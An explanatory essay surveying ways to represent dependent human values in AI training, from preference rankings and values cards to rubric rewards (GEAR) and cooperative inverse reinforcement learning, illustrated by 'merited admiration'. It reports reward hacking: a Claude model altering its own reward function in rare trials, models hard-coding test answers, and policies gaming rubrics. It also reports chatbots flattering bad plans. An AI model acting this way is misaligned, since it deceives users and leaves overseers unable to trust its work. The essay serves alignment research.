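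In support, Turner cites an experiment in which Anthropic tried to lead its model Claude step by step towards changing its own reward function. Claude did so in 8 of 33,000 trials, or about 0.02 percent. Turner accepts that recent models often find unintended ways to satisfy a task, such as writing code that contains the expected test answers instead of solving the problem. He found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in 2025, cut corners especially often. But he distinguishes this from wanting reward for its own sake. A model's written reasoning may not show which is happening. A model that mentions getting a higher reward may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, repeating a phrase from training data, pursuing reward as a means to something else, or valuing reward for its own sake.

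The distinction matters less for merited admiration. If a chatbot praises a bad business plan, its praise doesn't depend on merit, whether it is trying to get a high rating or flattering out of a habit formed in training. Models can also pick up this habit without reward, by imitating example answers, as Yang and colleagues found.

Turner defines a reward-seeking agent as one that would reliably choose reward without pizza over pizza without reward. Researchers could similarly test a chatbot by having it choose between winning a user's approval for a bad plan and improving the plan but annoying the user. If it kept choosing to improve the plan in situations unlike those in its training, that would be some evidence that it had learned to value good plans and not just approval. Researchers would need further tests to find out whether it cared about the user.

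## Can a richer target than a single score preserve the dependence?

If developers can't count on simple rewards to produce the right values, they could train on a more detailed account of what people value. Researchers have proposed structured descriptions of values, norms for particular roles, a separate reward for each value, written principles that a language model applies, and a set of possible objectives for a machine to choose between. Any of these preserves the dependence of one value on another only if it can represent that dependence and the representation still has an effect once training begins.

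### What preferences and plain text leave out

The survey of 94 papers found that most alignment research uses preferences as a stand-in for values. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Full-Stack Alignment* that this is a mistake. They study how to align AI systems together with the companies, markets and governments that use them, and they think this requires a better way of representing values.

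One complaint from Edelman and colleagues is that a ranking of options mixes values with everything else that affects choice, including addiction, fashion and social pressure. If someone puts their career ahead of their relationships, the ranking is the same whether they are ambitious or other people are pushing them. Economists have tried to exclude choices that people make under addiction or with poor information. Edelman and colleagues reply that somebody must then decide what counts as good information, which can't be determined from preferences.

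Another complaint is that a ranking can't easily record reasons, such as that someone values honesty *because* it enables trust, family *as part of* a flourishing life, or health *in order to* be there for their children. A ranking therefore hides the difference between constitutive dependence, as in the family example, and instrumental dependence, as in the health example. Edelman and colleagues add that many philosophers think values support one another. For instance, integrity may require both honesty and courage, which would make it a complex value.

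They concede that a utility function could encode such links, but only with "impractically large state spaces". That seems too pessimistic for merited admiration, since a formula with one interaction term ranks its four cases correctly. But the formula doesn't record why merit matters, which could matter in new cases. If a designer defined merit as having real data, the formula would approve of admiration for a scientist whose colleague did all the work. A system that also represented the reason, that people want credit for what they did themselves, might get this case right without a new rule.

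Written text can give reasons, and developers already use lists of principles to shape chatbots. Edelman and colleagues call this approach "values-as-text" and object that it leaves too much open. In their example, a chatbot is instructed to be helpful, and a student asks it for the answers to a take-home exam. Giving the answers would help the student pass, refusing would help the student learn, and explaining the concepts might do some of both. The word "helpful" doesn't determine which the chatbot should choose. Free text also allows statements that are hard to treat as values, such as "The AI should be fun", which came from a public consultation on a chatbot's principles.

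Text is still better than a ranking at stating a dependence. For example, "Praise work only if it deserves praise" states one in a short sentence. It is harder to ensure that a model applies that sentence consistently across conversations.

### Thick models of value

Edelman and colleagues want to replace both approaches with *thick models of value*. Philosophers call a concept such as "courageous" thick because it describes as well as evaluates, whereas "good" only evaluates. A thick model specifies the form a value must take without deciding which values people should hold, much as a grammar limits what counts as a sentence but not what anyone says. It might require a value to have a certain format, connect to a real practice, serve some function in human life, or improve on another value.

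Their main example is a project that three of them had already tried out. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) follow the philosopher Charles Taylor in defining values as criteria for choosing that aren't merely instrumental. Someone picking a restaurant for dinner with an old friend may want it to be open, which is merely instrumental, and intimate enough for a real conversation, which expresses a value.

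In their method, a chatbot interviews people about what they paid attention to in choices that mattered to them, then writes a *values card* with a title, a short summary and a list of things to attend to. Because the list is specific, "honesty" can become several cards. A person with the card "Epistemic Humility" attends to doubts about their own methods, while someone with "Honest Exchange" looks for ways a listener could misunderstand them.

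Participants next compare pairs of cards and say which is wiser in a given situation. One card is wiser than another if someone who learned to choose by it would no longer need the other. The wiser card may identify what was important about the other, or balance it against a further concern. These judgments form a *moral graph*, in which each arrow leads from a card to a wiser one and applies to a particular context.

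Klingefjord and colleagues tried this with a representative sample of 500 Americans and three deliberately divisive requests for advice, including one about abortion. They report that 89.1 percent of participants felt well represented by the process and 89 percent thought the final graph was fair, even if others didn't judge their value the wisest. Values from women who had sought advice about abortion often ended up at the top of the graph, although nobody had selected experts in advance.

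These figures show that people accepted the process, but approval ratings don't establish that the winning values are wise. Klingefjord and colleagues left training a model for future work. Edelman and colleagues suggest that the winning cards could guide the people or models that choose between a chatbot's answers. They also describe thick models as "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations, and leave open whether values gathered in this way can reliably guide an AI agent.

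A values card could state what merited admiration requires. For example, a hypothetical card called "Deserved Praise" might list what a teacher should look for, including what a student did well and errors that would make praise hollow. The moral graph might then include an arrow from "Encouragement" to "Deserved Praise" for situations in which a student asks for comments. But the arrow wouldn't show that encouragement loses its worth when the work is bad. The same arrow could appear if encouragement and accuracy were independent goods and "Deserved Praise" balanced them better. The dependence is therefore in the card's wording, which a model still has to interpret. Klingefjord and colleagues call the items on their cards "constitutive", but they mean that attending to these things is part of living well, not that one value is part of another.

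### Norms for a role

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, make a broader case against what they call *preferentism*. They use the word for a cluster of four claims:

- People act roughly so as to satisfy their preferences.
- Rational agents maximize expected utility.
- An AI that serves one person should satisfy that person's preferences.
- An AI that serves many people should satisfy their combined preferences.

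They challenge all four. In their view, people construct preferences from reasons and values, and these preferences vary with context. They conclude that learned rewards suit only narrow tasks where people are willing to measure their values on a common scale.

They propose holding an AI system to the standards of its social role instead. A general-purpose assistant should live up to the ideal of a good assistant, which may differ from what its user currently prefers. The people with a stake in the system should negotiate these standards. Developers would then ask people which standards are acceptable for the role, not only which of two answers they like more.

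A norm can include a condition, so a role's norms can make admiration depend on merit. For example, a referee for a scientific journal should praise a paper only if the work deserves it, however much the scientist who wrote it would enjoy the praise. For friendship, norms may be more useful than a score, because nobody can observe a chatbot's goodwill. A norm could forbid a chatbot from inventing personal experiences or professing affection that it may not have. This would remove some false signs of friendship, though it wouldn't give the user a friend. Developers could check transcripts for violations.

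The outcome would depend on who defines the role. If a company decides that its chatbot's role is to keep users cheerful, unmerited praise may not violate any norm. Developers would also need a way to train a system to follow the norms, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues present their work as a critical review and a research agenda. As part of that agenda, they suggest that systems learn evaluative concepts and use them as inputs when modelling how people decide. This would help directly, because merit could be one of these concepts, and the formula for merited admiration needs merit as an input.

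### One reward for each value

A more developed proposal keeps numerical rewards but learns several of them. Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, train a separate network for each value on a list. People compare pairs of histories once for each value, saying for instance which history is safer, and then say which they prefer overall. The comparisons for particular values teach the networks what each value means, and the overall comparisons show how much weight a person gives it. The person's total reward is

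R = w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + …

where the weights are positive and add up to 1. The algorithm groups people with similar weights and trains a policy that can act on the weights of any group.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method on simulated people in two small environments. In one, firefighters balance professionalism against saving lives no matter what. For 15 simulated people with five different sets of weights, the learned rewards matched an average of 96.8 percent of their overall comparisons, while an earlier algorithm matched 92.2 percent. In the other, a car balances reaching its destination against safety and comfort. For 28 simulated people, the learned rewards matched an average of 90.8 percent, and the earlier algorithm matched 89.0 percent.

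The simulated people all combined their values by a weighted sum, so the tests couldn't show what happens when one value depends on another. If the list contained admiration and merit, the total would be an additive reward and couldn't rank the four cases correctly, because any positive weight on admiration makes a fraud score higher when people admire it.

The designer can fix this by putting the interaction into the values themselves. The new list contains merited admiration, which scores *am* (with *a* for admiration and *m* for merit, as before), and the avoidance of unmerited admiration, which scores −a(1 − m). With equal weights, the total is

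0.5am − 0.5a(1 − m) = 0.5(−a + 2am)

This is half the intended score in every case, so the order is right. A neural network can learn a product such as *am* if its inputs include both facts. The method uses a weighted sum only to combine the networks, so it preserves a dependence within one value on the list but not between two values.

The new list can also represent disagreement. Someone who considers undeserved praise harmless would give almost all their weight to merited admiration, while someone who hates undeserved praise would give more weight to avoiding it. But the designer must notice the dependence when drawing up the list. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest future research on value systems that are non-linear or depend on context, which could let the learner find such interactions without the designer's help.

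### Constitutions, rubrics and the single-number objection

In 2022, Anthropic introduced a training method based on written principles, which it called a constitution. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) describes the method's two stages. In the first, a language model answers requests designed to elicit harmful replies, criticises its answers against the principles and rewrites them. Developers then train a model on the rewritten answers. In the second, a language model compares pairs of new answers, using one randomly chosen principle each time. Its judgements of which answer is less harmful replace human ratings in training a preference model, which supplies the reward.

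Pierucci and colleagues object that this last step undoes much of the benefit, because the preference model still gives each answer a single number, however rich the principles are. They call this a "scalar bottleneck" and argue that it brings back all the limits of ordinary reward.

The objection is right that a single number can't represent two options as being on a par or show the policy which principle an answer broke. But a number can reflect a dependence between values if the judge considers that dependence before giving a score. Choosing principles at random could prevent the judge from doing so. Suppose one principle favours warmer answers and another favours more accurate ones, and a judge compares warm but false praise with accurate criticism. Each answer wins half the time. If the constitution instead had a single principle favouring praise only when the work deserves it, the criticism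 would win every time.

More recent work often replaces general principles with a *rubric*, a checklist for a particular request. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) describes two ways to turn a rubric into a reward, both using a language model as a judge. In the first, the judge sees the whole rubric and gives the answer an overall score. The judge may consider how the criteria depend on one another, but you can't tell from the score alone whether it did. In the second, the judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight.

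Suppose a student's proof has a gap. A rubric gives 4 points for finding the gap and 2 points each for clarity, encouragement and advice about what to do next. An answer that misses the gap but does everything else earns 6 of the 10 points, while a blunt answer that only finds the gap earns 4. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) treats this as an opportunity for reward hacking, because a policy can make up for missing a critical criterion by meeting easier ones. As one alternative, it considers grouping criteria so that an answer earns credit only if it meets every criterion in a group.

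Other methods treat some criteria as essential. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) sets the whole reward to 0 if an answer fails any essential criterion. *RUBAS* (2026), a method for training safer AI agents, assigns a penalty score to the part of the rubric in which an answer breaks a strict rule. Setting the whole reward to 0 resembles the earlier example in which warmth was worthless without honesty. But it gives all failing answers the same score, so training can't favour the better ones. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) notes a similar problem with methods that reduce every verdict to yes or no, which produces many ties.

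Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* that different combinations of verdicts can also add up to the same reward. They treat the verdicts as evidence about an answer's overall quality, with some more informative than others, just as some exam questions reveal more about a student. This raised a small open model's average score on medical, scientific and general tests by 1.7 points over a standard training method. But they assume that meeting a criterion is always a sign of higher quality. Praise doesn't fit this assumption, because it is a good sign when the work is sound and a bad sign when it isn't.

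### Merited admiration on a rubric

Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, deal with dependence directly. They observe that an answer shouldn't get full credit for using evidence if its facts are wrong. Likewise, a penalty for leaving out a medical warning should apply only if the answer gives medical advice. Their method, GEAR, adds arrows to the rubric to show which criteria depend on which. It then adjusts the judge's verdict on each criterion:

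q = p × ∏(qⱼ + (1 − qⱼ)λⱼ)

Here *p* is the judge's estimate of the probability that the answer meets the criterion. The product runs over the criteria that this criterion depends on, and qⱼ is the adjusted probability for criterion *j*. λⱼ is the share of credit that remains if criterion *j* fails. Lv and colleagues set it to 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one, and 0 if the dependent criterion applies only when the other holds. The reward is the weighted sum of the adjusted probabilities, divided by the total of the positive weights.

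To see what this does for merited admiration, suppose a scientist asks a chatbot to assess a result. A designer could write four criteria:

1. The result is sound (weight 0).
2. The result is unsound (weight 0).
3. The answer expresses admiration, which counts only if the result is sound (weight 1).
4. The answer expresses admiration, which counts only if the result is unsound (weight −1).

The first two have no weight because the chatbot shouldn't earn a reward for the quality of someone else's work. If *a* is now the judge's probability that the answer expresses admiration and *m* its probability that the result is sound, the adjusted probabilities for the last two criteria are *am* and a(1 − m). The reward is

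am − a(1 − m) = −a + 2am

which is the formula for merited admiration. Without the arrows, the two admiration criteria would cancel out and admiration would have no effect on the reward.

Suppose the judge is 90 percent sure that the result is sound. An answer that clearly expresses admiration (a = 0.95) earns 0.76, while one that clearly doesn't (a = 0.05) earns 0.04, so training encourages admiration. If the judge is 90 percent sure that the result is unsound, the same answers earn −0.76 and −0.04, so training discourages admiration. The policy learns to admire some results and not others even though it receives only one number for each answer, so the scalar bottleneck doesn't necessarily destroy the dependence. But the policy learns to follow the judge's opinion of merit, so admiring a fraudulent result also earns 0.76 if the judge is 90 percent sure that it is sound.

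Lv and colleagues trained two small open models with different ways of combining the criteria. The table gives average scores on benchmarks for medical conversations, writing and legal reasoning.

| How the reward combines the criteria | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| Weighted sum, with the conditions written into each criterion | 69.9 | 70.4 |
| Arrows, with no credit if a prerequisite fails | 64.0 | 64.1 |
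| Arrows, with credit reduced gradually (GEAR) | 72.6 | 73.9 |

Writing the conditions into the text produced about half of GEAR's improvement, so stating a dependence in words helps, though less than using it in the calculation. When the experimenters rearranged the arrows at random, the score on the medical benchmark fell slightly below the weighted sum's, so the improvement seems to come from real dependencies.

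Removing all credit was worse than ignoring the dependencies. Lv and colleagues suggest this is because judges make mistakes, and a mistaken verdict on one criterion then removes credit for the criteria that depend on it. In 300 cases that people had labelled, removing all credit kept 23 percent of the credit for criteria whose conditions were met, and GEAR kept 65 percent.

A language model produced the scores in the table, but other evaluators also favoured GEAR. In a blind comparison of 250 pairs of answers, people chose GEAR's answer 73 percent of the time, excluding ties. But they judged how well the answers seemed to fit the rubric, not whether experts would find them correct. An audit of 180 arrows found that 92 percent were valid but didn't check for missing ones.

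GEAR can't restore a criterion that the rubric leaves out. It also doesn't allow circular relations, so it couldn't represent affection in which each of two friends is glad that the other is glad. It was tested on features that a judge can mostly read from the text of an answer. A rubric for friendship could have an arrow from real goodwill to kind words, but the judge would have to guess whether the goodwill was there.

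### An objective the machine doesn't know

The designer of a rubric decides what to reward before training starts. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) instead gives a machine an objective that it has to discover. It describes a game in which a human and a robot both receive the reward

R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ)

where *s* is the state of the world, aᴴ and aᴿ are their actions, and θ is a fixed parameter that only the human knows. The possible values of θ form a set, Θ, and both players start with the same probabilities for them. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives the example of a human and a robot preparing a meal, who each receive 1 if they make the right recipe and 0 otherwise. The robot has to work out the recipe from what the human does.

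The robot treats what it observes as evidence about a hidden quantity, which resembles evidentialism about human reward. This approach can also represent dependence, because one possible value of θ can stand for a reward with an interaction term.

Merited admiration is a simple test case. An assistant helps a scientist decide which results to publicise, and Θ contains two hypotheses, each with 50 percent probability. Under the first, she values all admiration, so the reward is *a*. Under the second, she values it only when it is merited, and the reward is −*a* + 2*am*. She begins by publicising a sound result. Both hypotheses predict this equally well, so the probabilities don't change.

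Then she and the assistant discover a serious flaw in another result that everyone else would admire, and she decides not to publicise it. To learn from this, the assistant needs to know how reliably she acts on what she wants. A common assumption, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss as *Boltzmann rationality*, is that the probability of a choice is proportional to e^(βU), where U is its expected utility. A higher β means she picks the better option more often. If β is 1, she had a 27 percent chance of holding the result back under the first hypothesis and a 73 percent chance under the second. The probability of the second hypothesis therefore rises to 73 percent. If she does the same with another flawed result, it rises to 88 percent.

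The assistant uses these probabilities to choose its actions. Suppose that, after the first flawed result, it can enter another one for a prize. The expected reward for entering is 0.27 − 0.73 = −0.46, so it doesn't. Before it had learned anything, the expected reward for entering would have been 0. With a penalty of 0.1 for asking her first, the expected reward for asking would have been 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, since the assistant would then enter the result only if she wanted it to. Its uncertainty therefore gives it a reason to ask, which a chatbot trained against a fixed reward model doesn't have.

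This works only if Θ includes the right objective. Suppose the scientist cares about merit, as before, but the designer has thought of only two possibilities, that she likes admiration (*a*) or that she dislikes it (−*a*). She publicises nine sound results and holds back a flawed one. Each result she publicises multiplies the odds that she likes admiration by *e*, about 2.7, and the one she holds back divides them by *e*, so the odds reach e⁸, or about 3,000 to 1.

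The assistant then enters the next flawed result for a prize without asking, because it is almost certain that it knows what she wants. The result she held back doesn't look suspicious to the assistant, because with β at 1 it expects her to turn down something she wants 27 percent of the time. More evidence of the same kind only makes it more confident. It can only move probability between the hypotheses in Θ, because the definition of the game includes no step for adding another. A designer might notice that she holds back only flawed results, but would need a record of the flaws.

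Including more hypotheses would reduce the risk but make the game harder to solve. According to *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the usual method must choose from a set of plans that grows exponentially with the number of possible objectives. If each plan assigns one of two human actions to each objective, 20 objectives give more than a million plans.

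Zhi-Xuan and colleagues count this whole approach as preferentist because it assumes that some reward function describes what the person wants. If the scientist regards a prize and an old friendship as on a par, her objective lies outside Θ no matter how many reward functions the designer includes in it.
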